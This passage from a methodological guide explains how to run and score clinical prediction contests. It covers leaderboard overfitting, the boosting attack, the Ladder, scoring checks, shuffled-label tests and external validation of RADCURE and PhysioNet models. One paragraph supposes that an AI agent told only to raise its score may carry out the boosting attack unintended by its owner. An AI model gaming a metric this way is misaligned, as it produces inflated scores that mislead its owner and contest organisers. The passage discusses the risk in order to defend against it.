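| 3 | 1, 4, 6 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 2, 6, 7 | 3 | No |
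| 5 | 3, 5 | 2 | No |
| Majority of 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 6 | |

The majority vote is right for six patients, more than any of the guessed submissions it combines. Each one the participant kept was right slightly more often than wrong, and the mistakes were mostly on different patients, so the vote cancelled many of them.

The same method works with AUROC if the participant averages the random risks from every submission that scored above 0.5. The table shows the estimated resulting scores on a test set like RADCURE's.

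| Random submissions | AUROC of the best one | AUROC of the average of those above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

With 500 submissions, a participant with no medical data could expect to match the RADCURE winner's AUROC of 0.823, but their predictions for any other patients would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

Blum and Hardt tested the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score improved steadily with more submissions, while performance on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. They also proved that the false gain can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden examples. Rounding the scores does not prevent this unless it is coarser than about 1/√n. For 750 patients that is 0.037, and rounding that coarse would hide most of the real differences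 between good models.

Running participants' code on hidden data does not stop the attack either. A program can calculate a random-looking risk from each patient's identifier, so each patient gets the same risk every time.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to show a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best. They call the method the Ladder and state it for errors, where lower is better. For a score where higher is better, it works as follows:

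1. Choose a step η, such as 0.02, and set the team's displayed score R to zero.
2. When an entry arrives, calculate its score S on the hidden patients.
3. If S is greater than R + η, replace R with S, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise leave R as it is.
4. Show the team R and nothing else.

With a step of 0.02, five entries might produce this display:

| Entry | Actual score | Displayed score |
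|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.741 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.752 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.765 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.772 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.787 | 0.78 |

The team cannot tell whether its second entry scored 0.752 or 0.600, so it cannot build on an improvement that may be luck. The method also defeats the boosting attack, because each lucky guess raises the score that the next one must beat. Even after thousands of random submissions, the attacker will have found only a few that improved the displayed score.

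Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the displayed score will be close to the true performance of the team's best entry so far, however the team chooses its entries. The proof relies on how little the team learns. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.02 at most 50 times, and every other reply is the same message reporting no improvement. This limits the number of possible sequences of replies, and therefore the number of models to which those replies could lead the team. The hidden data set only has to be large enough to score all of those models accurately.

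The Ladder's possible error grows very slowly with the number of entries. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 can make an ordinary leaderboard's error ten times as large, but it raises the upper limit on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter. The drawback is that a team gets no estimate for entries that fail to improve on its best.

For a clinical contest, however, the guarantee is too weak to be very useful. With 750 patients and 15 entries, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the displayed score will be within about 0.33 of the true score with 95% probability, even with the best step size. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take about 230,000 patients. The formula covers the worst case, and actual errors should usually be far smaller. It applies to measures that average an error over patients, such as accuracy, and would need adapting for AUROC, which compares pairs of patients.

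Choosing the step in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new entry with the previous best patient by patient and requires an improvement of more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose that, among 750 patients, a new entry corrects 40 predictions but gets 20 wrong that were previously right. Its accuracy rises by 0.027, which exceeds the required 0.010, so the team sees the new score. If it corrects 33 and gets 27 newly wrong, the gain of 0.008 is too small and the displayed score does not change.

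They replayed 1,785 submissions from the Kaggle contest through this version. Among the top ten in the final ranking, only sixth and eighth place swapped. The Ladder thus had little effect on the top of the ranking in an ordinary contest, though this one had 3,600 examples on its public leaderboard.

### Adapting the Ladder to small test sets

The automatic version has a weakness when the test set is small. If a participant changes the yes/no predictions for two patients and both new predictions are correct, accuracy rises by 2/n, where n is the number of patients in the test set. The required improvement is about 1.4/n, so the team sees a new score. If either new prediction is wrong, the displayed score stays the same. A participant who starts with random guesses for 100 patients could test 50 separate pairs this way. Both guesses would be wrong in about a quarter of the pairs, and correcting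 them would raise accuracy from 50% to about 75% in 51 submissions.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), by organisers of the DREAM contests, also reports that the Ladder can allow severe overfitting on small samples, and proposes three variants. LadderBoot displays a score calculated on a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the test-set patients. Some patients count more than once and others not at all, so the displayed score only approximates the exact one. BayesBootLadder replaces the Ladder's test of improvement with one that gives patients random weights and works with any measure, including AUROC. BayesBootLadderBoot combines the two variants.

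*Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors* (Cichońska, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that used a variant of this kind. Teams predicted how strongly drug-like compounds bind to certain proteins, and in one practice round they could submit once a day for 60 days. The organisers' program compared each entry with the team's previous one on 10,000 bootstrap samples and returned a new score only if the new entry did better in more than 75% of them.

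This threshold is lenient, since about one in four new entries that were no better than the old one would pass by chance. The final round gave better protection because it used 25 compounds that had not appeared in the earlier test data. The 20 teams that took part in both main rounds improved their raw scores, but the improvement was no longer significant once the organisers compared it with a baseline model on the same data.

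The DREAM lung cancer contest used a simpler method. Mason, one of its organisers, announced on the forum that each team could make five valid submissions per task instead of two, but would see the average score from ten bootstrap samples instead of the exact score. Averaging ten samples adds noise of roughly a third of the standard error. On a test set as precise as RADCURE's, that is about 0.007, which would hide tiny changes but not a chance gain of 0.03. If the organisers draw new samples each time, a team can submit the same model repeatedly and average out the noise. Organisers can prevent this by reusing the same samples for identical predictions.

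A participant in that thread also pointed out that the organisers had published the scores of their baseline models after some teams had already submitted. Teams that had waited could use these scores, which showed that the number of mutations in a tumour was a useful predictor in the hidden trial, while a protein that doctors commonly measure was not. Mason replied that the scores were meant for debugging, not for choosing predictors. Baseline scores on hidden patients still give participants feedback, so organisers should release them either before any team submits or after all submissions are in.

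### Evidence from Kaggle

Ordinary contests have often shown much less overfitting than these attacks suggest. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle usually splits its hidden data at random into a public part, used for leaderboard scores, and a private part, used for the final ranking. A model that had overfitted to the public part should do worse on the private part.

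In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between scores on the two parts of the test data was mostly within two percentage points, and the differences centred on zero. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest contests, the scores differed by about one point at most. The other 86 contests, which used AUROC and similar measures, gave similar results, but Roelofs and colleagues lacked the data to calculate the uncertainty. They found mild signs of overfitting, because the gaps for the leading submissions were larger than an idealised model of chance would produce. They concluded that overfitting had not been a serious danger, and questioned whether limits on reusing test data make results more reliable.

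The size of the test sets explains much of this result. The largest accuracy contest had 35,247 submissions but also 249,344 public examples, which gives a standard error of at most 0.001. Even if all the submissions were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would overstate accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. On a test set with RADCURE's standard error of 0.023, the same number of submissions would inflate the best AUROC by almost 0.10.

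Participants' habits probably helped as well. Blum and Hardt note that people who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model scores well above their old one are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

Clinical contests look more like the exceptions in the Kaggle study, which were five accuracy contests with unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One had a split that was not random, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had 90 public examples, and the others had 209 and 100 private examples. Roelofs and colleagues attribute the gaps to the splits and to noise, not to adaptive overfitting. That is reasonable, but it leaves little evidence on whether small test sets lead to adaptive overfitting. They suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples, more than thirteen times as many as RADCURE had. A contest with many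 recordings per patient should count patients, since recordings from one person tend to resemble each other.

### What different contests allow

| Contest | Feedback during the contest | Patients or data used for the final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| RADCURE | None | 750 later patients, up to three models per team |
| PhysioNet 2026 | 15 scored entries at one hospital | Another hospital, one entry per team |
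| DREAM, leukaemia | One score a week for 12 weeks | The same pool of 100 patients |
| DREAM, preterm birth | Five scores | The same test data, with the best entry counting |
| DREAM, rheumatoid arthritis | 100 scores for one task, unlimited for the other | A separate cohort, two entries per task |
| DREAM, gene regulation | 20 scores a week on 13% of the test data | The other 87% |

The number of scores a team receives matters less than whether the same patients are also used to choose the winner. In the arthritis contest described in *Crowdsourced assessment of common genetic contribution to predicting anti-TNF treatment response*, the leaderboard used 675 people from the training cohort. A team could fit its model to those people, but this would not help it in the separate cohort used to choose the winner. *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation*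 describes a similarly generous policy, which is easier to adopt when the test examples are DNA sequences instead of patients.

The preterm birth contest allowed fewer submissions but protected less well against inflated scores. *Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* reports that organisers scored up to five submissions per team on the test data and kept the best as the final entry. If a team's five models were equally good and their errors independent, its best score would be 1.16 standard errors too high on average, even before any comparison with other teams.

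In *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis*, Noren, Long and colleagues (2016) tried to limit overfitting by scoring submissions each week on a different random sample of about 75% of the leukaemia patients. But any two samples shared about three-quarters of their patients, and an average patient counted towards nine of the twelve weekly scores. The best AUROC for predicting response to treatment rose by 6% between the first week and the best week. Some of that rise may be luck, because the best score so far can never fall, and the organisers had no untouched patients on whom to check this.

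RADCURE returned no test scores, so teams could not adaptively overfit to its test set. Selecting the best of twelve entries would still inflate the winner's AUROC by 0.037 if all twelve were equally good and independent. The entries differed a lot in quality and several used similar methods, so the actual inflation was probably much smaller. Without test scores, a team might discover a serious mistake only after the deadline. Organisers could reduce this risk by telling each team only whether its file is valid and whether it beats a simple baseline, which would reveal very little about individual patients.

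### Why PhysioNet uses another hospital for validation

PhysioNet allows each team five entries in the trial phase and ten in the official phase, all scored on patients from the validation hospital. Each team then chooses one entry to be scored on patients from the test hospital. A team that learned every outcome at the validation hospital could top the leaderboard, but the final test would use different patients.

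Taking the validation patients from a different hospital than the test patients also stops teams from using the leaderboard to tune their models to the test hospital. For example, a team could submit an entry that labels everyone healthy. Its accuracy would equal the share of healthy validation patients, so the team would learn how common cognitive impairment is among them and could adjust its threshold to match. If those patients came from the test hospital, the adjustment would help in the final ranking, and the contest would no longer test models at an unfamiliar hospital.

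The drawback is that the validation score is a poorer guide to the final result, so a team that chooses its final entry by this score alone may choose badly. A safer choice is a model that also does reasonably well when the team leaves out each training hospital in turn.

### Automated agents and submission limits

Submission limits matter more now that AI agents make new entries easy to produce. Entries written by the same few agents may resemble each other, which would reduce the inflation from picking the best score. But an agent can also use each score to choose its next entry. If its only instruction is to raise the score, it may end up running something like the boosting attack without its owner intending it.

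A limit on entries per team works only if one person cannot register many teams. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, even with the Ladder, the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The danger is greater on an ordinary leaderboard, where fifty accounts with 15 entries each would allow 750 random submissions, enough to reach an AUROC of about 0.88 on a test set like RADCURE's. PhysioNet asks for every team member's full name, affiliation and official email address, which makes false teams harder to create. It may also delay a team's second entry within 24 hours, which slows an agent that needs each score to plan its next entry.

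Organisers can test their limits on entries and leaderboard detail before launch by running a practice leaderboard on some of the training patients instead of the hidden ones. They give an agent the planned number of entries, tell it to raise its score by any means, and then score its final entry on another group of patients. If the leaderboard score is much higher than the score on that group, they should allow fewer entries or show less detail.

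## Scoring the entries and declaring a winner

When submissions close, the organisers hold both the predictions and the outcomes, and nobody else can check their arithmetic until they publish. Working in a fixed order makes mistakes easier to find:

1. Close submissions at the announced time, and apply the rule for teams that have not chosen a final entry.
2. Lock the files. Store them where nobody can change them, and record a checksum for each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
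3. Check that each file has one valid prediction for every test patient.
4. Run the published scoring script on every entry, with random codes in place of team names.
5. Have a second person calculate the scores with a separate program, using the locked files and the written rules.
6. Estimate the uncertainty of the scores and of the differences between them.
7. Apply the tie-break rule.
8. Send each team its result and hear appeals.
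9. Publish the ranking, the scoring code and any corrections.

The rule in step 1 keeps organisers from choosing an entry on a team's behalf. In 2025, PhysioNet said it would use the entry with the highest validation score if a team did not clearly choose one.

The second person needs a separate program because running the same script twice would repeat any mistakes in it. Both programs should first score a set of invented patients for which the correct AUROC and average precision are known. The six patients used earlier to explain the measures would work, since model X should get an AUROC of 0.875 and an average precision of 0.833 on them. A file that gives every patient the same risk should get an AUROC of 0.5.

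Scoring scripts are harder to check when each contest has its own. Cokelaer, Bansal and colleagues (2016) report in *DREAMTools* that the DREAM contests had accumulated scoring code in several programming languages, some of it published only in outline. They gathered most of it into one package with automatic tests, so that researchers can score a new method on a past contest.

### Scoring errors

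In the 2023 Algonauts contest, teams predicted brain activity in people looking at pictures. A participant, ChanceLevel (2023), reported in *The Algonauts Project 2023* that the score for one brain region had dropped from a perfect 100 to 67.7 after the organisers corrected their program. The organisers replied that they had fixed the handling of undefined correlations, which arise when a set of values never varies, and had replaced a median with a mean. The first change repaired a fault, but the second was a repair only if the written rules called for a mean. ChanceLevel asked for the scoring code so that participants could check the scoring themselves.

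AIcrowd, a contest website, had to withdraw winners it had already announced. In *An update on Task 1 API Track Winners*, the company attributes the mistake to its own final compilation of the results. The corrected scores of the top three were 0.575, 0.572 and 0.563. Neither contest was medical, but any organiser has to compile scores into a ranking, and the second person should repeat that step too.

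A smaller slip appears in the results of PhysioNet's 2025 challenge, where teams used heart tracings to find people with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. Reyna, Saghafi and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Chagas disease from the ECG*, write that 40 teams qualified for a rank, but their table lists 39 and skips 28th place. One unranked team has the same mean score as the 27th-placed team. The organisers probably moved it to the unranked list after numbering the others.

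Some scores suggest that a program has failed. The 2025 measure was the share of infected patients found among the 5% with the highest predicted risk, and the scoring script treated tied patients as if they were in random order. A program that gives everyone the same risk therefore scores exactly 0.050. Two of the 65 teams scored 0.050 on all three sources of test data. Another scored 0.279 and 0.104 on two sources but 0.050 on the third, so its program probably failed there. If it had received the median score on that source, it would have come 21st instead of 34th. Organisers should investigate such scores before announcing results, because their own files may have caused the failure.

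### Independence

An entrant who works beside the organisers may know which records caused trouble or when treatment changed, even without having seen any outcomes. PhysioNet's ban on its organisers' close colleagues guards against this. DoseRAD2026's *Timeline* sets a looser rule, under which people at the organisers' institutes may enter unless they are organisers, contributors or data providers. They cannot win a prize if they have published with an organiser in the previous two years.

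Organisers may also want to show how well their own method works. CAMMA's *tool presence detection challenge results*, from a contest on recognising surgical tools, include an entry by co-organisers that had the third-highest score but was excluded from the competition. *Inferring binding specificities of human transcription factors with the wisdom of crowds* describes a contest on how proteins bind to DNA, in which the organisers reserved the right to score their own solutions afterwards without ranking them.

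Entrants also need to be independent of one another, since a group that enters as several teams gets extra attempts. PhysioNet lets a university or company enter more than one team if the teams share no members, code or ideas, but does not allow two teams from the same research group. In doubtful cases it requires an official letter confirming that the teams work in separate facilities and never interact. A class of students counts as one team. If the organisers find a breach, they bar the team from winning a prize and publicly mark its entry as possibly associated with another.

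*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, which describes PhysioNet's 2019 contest, gives a scientific reason for these rules. The organisers often combine the final entries into one model, and agreement between near-copies can be mistaken for agreement between independent researchers.

In a challenge at one institution, such as RADCURE, organisers and entrants may well be colleagues. Kazmierski et al. sometimes call the entrants "independent investigators" and sometimes "research partners". Their two papers describe each entry's method but do not say who made it, and neither does the introduction to bhklab's code repository. Readers therefore cannot tell how closely any entrant worked with the organisers.

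The first and fourth entries shared a method, and the supplement to the 2021 paper by Kazmierski and colleagues describes a single framework behind the second, third and twelfth. Only four teams were involved, so the results amount to fewer than twelve independent attempts.

Organisers in this position can publish each entrant's department, any joint papers with the organisers and any access to the patients' records. They can also ask someone at another institution to do the second scoring.

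### Retraining the code on altered data

PhysioNet trains every entry itself, so it can test whether the training code learns from the data. In the kind of test the 2026 rules describe, the organisers alter the training set, for example by adding missing or impossible values, changing the share of positive patients, or making the set much smaller or larger. They then train the model on the altered set and score it on patients whose data they have not changed. An entry fails if its code crashes or its score barely changes.

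The most revealing change is to shuffle the labels, randomly reassigning outcomes among the training patients. This leaves nothing to learn, so the retrained model should usually do much worse. If its AUROC only falls from 0.80 to 0.79, its performance came from something other than the training labels. The team may have hidden a finished model in the code, perhaps one trained on data it should not have had. There are also innocent explanations, such as a bug that loads an old model instead of the new one. In either case, another hospital could not use the code to train a model on its own patients.

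In *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings*, Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the 53 working entries in PhysioNet's 2022 challenge learned from the training labels. They retrained each entry on part of the training set with the labels shuffled. Thirty-five passed by scoring worse than before. The other 18 crashed or scored the same or better, but the paper does not say how many did each, so the number that ignored the labels is unknown. The organisers disqualified nobody for failing because they had not told teams exactly what the test would be.

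An entry can fail even if its team didn't cheat. Two of the ranked 2022 entries had an accuracy of 0.208, equal to the share of test patients with a murmur, so they had evidently labelled every patient as having one. A model that does this gets the same score whatever labels it is trained on.

A simple model that does learn from its training data can also fail the shuffled-label test by chance. Suppose a logistic regression that uses only age has an AUROC of 0.75. If it is retrained on shuffled labels, its predicted risk is equally likely to rise or fall slightly with age, so its AUROC will be either 0.75 or 0.25. After one shuffle, it has an even chance of looking as though it had learned nothing, but the chance that its score stays at 0.75 through five shuffles is only about 3%. A fixed formula, such as the age divided by 100 that led PhysioNet's 2026 trial phase, would keep its score every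 time. Organisers should therefore repeat the shuffle several times before they reject an entry.

The test cannot detect every problem. If a model learns from a leak in the training data, such as the recording date, shuffling the labels also removes the leak, and the score falls as it should. A team could also start with a model that already contains prohibited information and train it further, so that its score changes enough to pass.

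### How certain is RADCURE's ranking?

The top three entries in the RADCURE challenge had AUROCs of 0.823, 0.816 and 0.808. Kazmierski and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for each from 10,000 bootstrap samples. Each sample contained 103 patients drawn with replacement from the 103 who died within two years, and 647 drawn the same way from the survivors. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs.

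A bootstrap should resample patients, not recordings. REDS-II, one source of PhysioNet's 2025 test data, began with 1,979 recordings from 631 people. The organisers made about 55 slightly altered copies of each recording from an uninfected person to lower the share of infected cases to 2%. Resampling individual recordings would treat these copies as different people and make the confidence interval too narrow.

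The intervals for RADCURE's top three were 0.777–0.866, 0.767–0.860 and 0.758–0.856. They overlap almost completely, but that does not mean the models are equally good, because scores from the same patients tend to rise and fall together. In a paired comparison, the program scores both models on each bootstrap sample, subtracts one score from the other and calculates an interval for the difference. The standard error of the difference is

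√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between them across the samples. The published intervals imply standard errors of 0.023, 0.024 and 0.025. The papers do not give ρ, so the table shows the results for several values.

| ρ | 95% interval for the lead over second (0.007) | Samples in which second place beats the winner | 95% interval for the lead over third (0.015) | Samples in which third place beats the winner |
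|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.057 to 0.071 | 42% | −0.051 to 0.081 | 33% |
| 0.8 | −0.022 to 0.036 | 32% | −0.015 to 0.045 | 16% |
| 0.9 | −0.013 to 0.027 | 25% | −0.006 to 0.036 | 8% |
| 0.95 | −0.008 to 0.022 | 17% | 0.000 to 0.030 | 3% |

Even with a correlation of 0.95, the second-placed model would win in about one sample in six.

Kazmierski and colleagues report that the winner's AUROC was significantly higher than that of every other entry except the runner-up. They used a one-sided t test and corrected for making eleven comparisons. Without a correction, testing each comparison at the usual 5% level would give at least one false claim 43% of the time if all twelve models were equally good and the comparisons were independent. The organisers controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all the differences declared significant, at 5%.

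Neither paper reports which numbers went into the t test. A t test compares the averages of two sets of values, but each entry had only one AUROC on the test set. The organisers may have used the bootstrap scores as the two sets. That would be a mistake, because generating more bootstrap samples adds no evidence. If they had treated all 10,000 samples as separate observations, the winner's lead of 0.007 over second place would have been about 21 standard errors, and so highly significant. They found that lead non-significant, so they cannot have run the test that way. With only 30 bootstrap samples, however, the same faulty test would typically give the published pattern, in which the winner is significantly better than the third entry but not the second.

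Nothing in the papers shows that they did this. They may have calculated the standard error of each paired difference correctly and called the result a t test. If so, the claim about third place requires a correlation above roughly 0.93. This is possible, since both models used the same medical facts and a measure of the tumour, but the papers give no figure to confirm it.

The one-sided test is also a problem. Such a test is appropriate when researchers decide beforehand which model they expect to do better, but here the winner was identified from the scores. If two models are equally good, testing whether the higher-scoring one is better doubles the chance of a false claim, from 5% to 10%.

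The winner's lead of 0.107 over twelfth place is nearly three standard errors even if their scores are uncorrelated, so it is probably real. The published evidence does not establish which of the top three models is best. The test outcomes and the code for every entry are now public, so other researchers could regenerate the predictions and run the paired comparison.

### How rankings change with the data and the formula

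Rankings in biomedical image contests often change with the choice of test cases, the ranking formula or the experts who labelled the images. PhysioNet's 2025 results show how much a team's rank can change with the choice of test data in a contest that did not involve images. The table gives ranks among the 39 listed teams, calculated from their scores on each source of test data.

| Team | Overall rank | REDS-II | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil |
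|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomed-Cardio | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 (tied) |
| Ahus AIM | 5 | 2 | 6 | 26 (tied) |
| CinCo Amigos | 7 | 7 | 21 (tied) | 1 |
| EPBandoleroLab | 30 | 33 | 27 | 2 (tied) |

Some of this movement is chance. Of the roughly 280 infected people in ELSA-Brasil, CinCo Amigos found about 46 and Ahus AIM found 26, so 20 people separate first place from 26th. The overall winner's position is more secure, because it led on the other two sources and its mean score was 0.323, well above the runner-up's 0.283. The next three teams had means of 0.280, 0.271 and 0.269, and the published table gives no intervals to show whether such small differences matter.

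The 2022 murmur contest was closer, with the winner at a weighted accuracy of 0.780 and two teams tied for second at 0.776. The scoring formula gave a patient with a murmur five times the weight of a patient without one. The test set had about 470 cases, so either runner-up could have taken first place if it had correctly labelled one more patient who had a murmur.

*A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm* reports that rankings in that contest also changed markedly between the validation and test sets. The paper suggests that teams had tuned their models to a small validation set that was not entirely representative. In the validation set, 38% of patients had an abnormal outcome, compared with 51% in the test set.

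Organisers can report the uncertainty in the ranking by re-ranking all the entries in each bootstrap sample, then publishing the range of ranks for each entry and how often it came first. The entry with the highest official score still wins the prize, but readers can see whether another set of patients would probably have produced a different winner.

Claims that a combined model beats the winner need the same scrutiny. Kazmierski and colleagues (2021) averaged the predictions of all twelve RADCURE entries and described the result as better than any single entry. The combined model's AUROC was 0.825 against the winner's 0.823, a gain of less than a tenth of a standard error, and its average precision was lower, at 0.495 against 0.505.

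For the 2025 contest, Reyna and colleagues averaged the ten entries with the highest test scores and evaluated the combined model on the same test set. On ELSA-Brasil it scored 0.146 against the winner's 0.125, a difference of about six infected people. On REDS-II it scored 0.389 against the winner's 0.468. They describe the combined model as more stable across sources, which these two results support. But its ten entries were chosen by their scores on that same test set, so its own scores are probably a little too high.

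The 2022 organisers used a cleaner method. They chose how many entries to combine using the validation set, then scored the combined models on the test set. Reyna and colleagues found that these models did slightly better than the winner at detecting murmurs and slightly worse at the contest's other task, but neither difference was significant.

### Appeals and publication

RADCURE's organisers announced the winners the day after they finished scoring, and their published timetable has no period for objections. PhysioNet posted preliminary scores for its 2025 contest on 24 September and gave teams until noon on 29 September to report an incorrect ranking status or other errors. But the same message congratulated the winners, so a successful objection could have meant publicly withdrawing a prize. It is safer to send teams their results privately, settle any objections and then announce the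 winner. The appeal notice also needs checking, since PhysioNet (2023) gave its deadline as 13 October 2022, a year too early.

Appeals should concern facts, such as whether the organisers scored the right file or applied a rule correctly. Someone who took no part in the scoring should decide each appeal. Teams that object to the scoring measure should say so before the organisers calculate any scores.

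Organisers should also publish the scores of entries that did not qualify for a prize, because readers looking for the best methods need those as well as the official ranking. PhysioNet ranks only teams that meet conditions unrelated to model performance, such as submitting a paper and registering for its conference. In 2025, 26 of the 65 scored teams were unranked, and one had a mean score that would have placed it sixth. PhysioNet forbids unranked teams from saying where they would have ranked, to avoid confusion about the official result.

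Two reporting guidelines cover much of what else organisers should publish. Under BIAS, a 2020 checklist for biomedical image analysis contests, organisers should state who could see the test labels and when, whether their colleagues could enter, and how they ranked entries, handled missing results and assessed the variability of the ranking. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies of prediction models, includes performance estimates with confidence intervals and statements on funding, conflicts of interest, the study protocol, and access to data and code.

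Both RADCURE papers appeared before TRIPOD+AI, but they met several of its requirements by giving intervals for every entry and publishing the protocol and code. To meet the aims of BIAS as well, they would need to report how the entrants were connected to the organisers and how stable the ranking was. A one-line description of the data used in the t test would let readers judge the claim about third place.

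## Testing the best models on other patients

RADCURE's organisers could show that the winning model performed best on 750 patients from one cancer centre, but not that it would perform best, or even be useful, elsewhere. External validation tests a finished model on patients from another institution or data source.

A model's score can change at a new hospital even if the disease behaves the same there, because the mix of patients is different. Suppose 1,000 patients are split equally between throat cancers with a two-year death rate of 10% and other cancers with a rate of 30%. A model that uses only cancer type would have an AUROC of 0.66. At a hospital that treats only the throat cancers, the same model would predict the same risk for everyone and score 0.5.

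Measurements also differ between hospitals. The winning RADCURE model used tumour volume, which is calculated from the outline radiation oncologists draw when planning treatment. If doctors elsewhere draw outlines with a 10% larger radius, the volumes will be 33% larger, and the model will tend to overstate everyone's risk. Its ranking of patients might hardly change, so the AUROC would not reveal the problem.

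Data from later patients is often easier to obtain than data from patients elsewhere, and DREAM used it in its challenge on predicting mortality from health records. But like a date-based split, testing on later patients from the original hospital doesn't show how well a model works at other hospitals.

### Planning the tests before launch

Organisers should arrange tests at other hospitals before the challenge starts. If they wait until they know which model won, they may look for hospitals where it is likely to do well, and a disappointing result may never be published. A written agreement with each hospital can specify which patients will be included, who will run the models and when, and commit everyone to publishing the scores. It should also list the inputs the hospital can supply. If a hospital does not record general fitness, for example, teams need to know before they build models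 that depend on it.

Sending the model to the hospital avoids moving patient records. Kazmierski and colleagues gave two outside groups their code, documentation and trained models, offered technical help, and asked them to run the models on their own computers. Organisers should lock the models before sending them, so nobody can adjust them after seeing the first results. They should also send the baseline models for comparison.

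The outside hospitals should use the same eligibility rules, although the same rule can affect each hospital's data differently. RADCURE's organisers applied their rules, including the two-year follow-up rule, to the outside data. Suppose two hospitals both have a true two-year death rate of 15%, but one loses touch with 10% of its survivors before two years and the other with 40%. Because the follow-up rule excludes these survivors, the recorded death rates would be 16% and 23%. A model with accurate predictions would appear to understate the risk at the second hospital. Organisers should therefore compare follow-up at each hospital before they compare scores.

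They also need to decide whether to allow recalibration, which adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to a new hospital. A common method is

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the original risk and p′ the adjusted one. Changing a raises or lowers everyone's risk, while b spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 14% at a hospital where 25% of patients die. Doubling everyone's odds would roughly correct this, and a patient with a predicted risk of 10% would then have one of 18%. As long as b is positive, the AUROC does not change.

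Recalibration uses outcomes from the new hospital, so fitting and scoring it on the same patients would make the model look better than it is. The protocol can reserve the hospital's earlier patients for recalibration and require scores on the later patients with and without recalibration. It should also set a minimum number of patients for recalibration. In a group of 137 with a true death rate of 13.7%, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 20%, and recalibrating on so few patients might make the predictions worse.

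### RADCURE at three other centres

Kazmierski and colleagues tested the top three entries and the best deep-learning entry, which placed fifth, on patients from Maastricht in the Netherlands, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and Poznan in Poland. The last two columns of the table are estimates that assume the same death rate as in RADCURE's test set. The actual rates differed, so they are only a rough guide to precision.

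| Cohort | Patients | Who ran the models | Deaths within two years | Margin of error for the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht | 137 | RADCURE's organisers | 19 | ±0.10 |
| MD Anderson | 627 | Dana-Farber Cancer Institute | 86 | ±0.05 |
| Poznan | 298 | Greater Poland Cancer Centre | 41 | ±0.07 |

The Maastricht and MD Anderson data came from a public archive, and only the Poznan data were private. The work by Dana-Farber and Poznan is good evidence that other institutions can run the code, but it is not an independent check, because people from both institutions are among the paper's authors.

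The three cohorts add up to 1,062 patients, but the paper's introduction gives a total of 873 and does not explain the difference of 189. Perhaps the whole MD Anderson collection has 627 patients and only 438 of them met the selection criteria. Reducing the Poznan cohort to 109 would also give 873. The difference matters because with 438 patients, the estimated number of deaths at MD Anderson would be about 60 instead of 86. Organisers can avoid this uncertainty by publishing how many patients were excluded at each outside centre and why.

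Performance fell in two of the three cohorts, though every model still did significantly better than guessing. The exception was probably Maastricht, because the third- and fifth-placed entries scored higher there than in Toronto. Maastricht had so few deaths, perhaps 19, that chance could easily account for the higher scores.

The winner still ranked first at Maastricht and MD Anderson, but the runner-up, a simpler model, beat it in Poznan. Kazmierski and colleagues suggest that the declines in performance came from differences between the patients and, especially for the third and fifth entries, differences in how the hospitals took the scans. Poznan, for example, had an unusually large share of patients with HPV-negative cancers.

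The change of order in Poznan is weak evidence against the winner. Even if the winner's true lead over the runner-up were 0.007 everywhere, as measured in Toronto, it would come out ahead at all three centres only about 30% of the time in cohorts of these sizes. This assumes that the chance errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.9. The outside tests, like the original test, are therefore too small to settle which of the two models is better.

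The MD Anderson result matters more for doctors. Only the winning model did better there than tumour volume alone, and its advantage was small, so a hospital with similar patients that already measures tumour volume would gain little from installing it. A partial explanation may be that tumour site could not help a model rank these patients, because all of them had cancer of the oropharynx, compared with 53% of RADCURE's test set.

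The paper reports the AUROC and C-index, but not calibration, for the outside centres. Readers therefore cannot tell whether about one in ten Poznan patients with a predicted risk of 10% died.

### Chagas disease: a different kind of patient

PhysioNet's 2025 Chagas challenge included data from several outside sources in its official test. The task was screening rather than prognosis, but prognostic models face the same difficulties when applied to new patients.

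Teams trained on three public collections. The largest had 335,621 recordings from Brazil, labelled from patients' own reports. Another had 1,631 recordings, all from infected Brazilians, and the third had 21,779 from Europeans whom the organisers assumed to be uninfected. The hidden data came from three other Brazilian sources, where blood tests had shown who was infected. The table gives the median scores reported by Reyna and colleagues. Each score is the share of infected people who were in the top 5% by predicted risk.

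| Hidden data | Patients and equipment | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| REDS-II, validation set | Many with symptoms | 0.279 |
| REDS-II, test set | Same source as the validation set | 0.275 |
| SaMi-Trop 3, test set | Similar patients, different recording machines | 0.236 |
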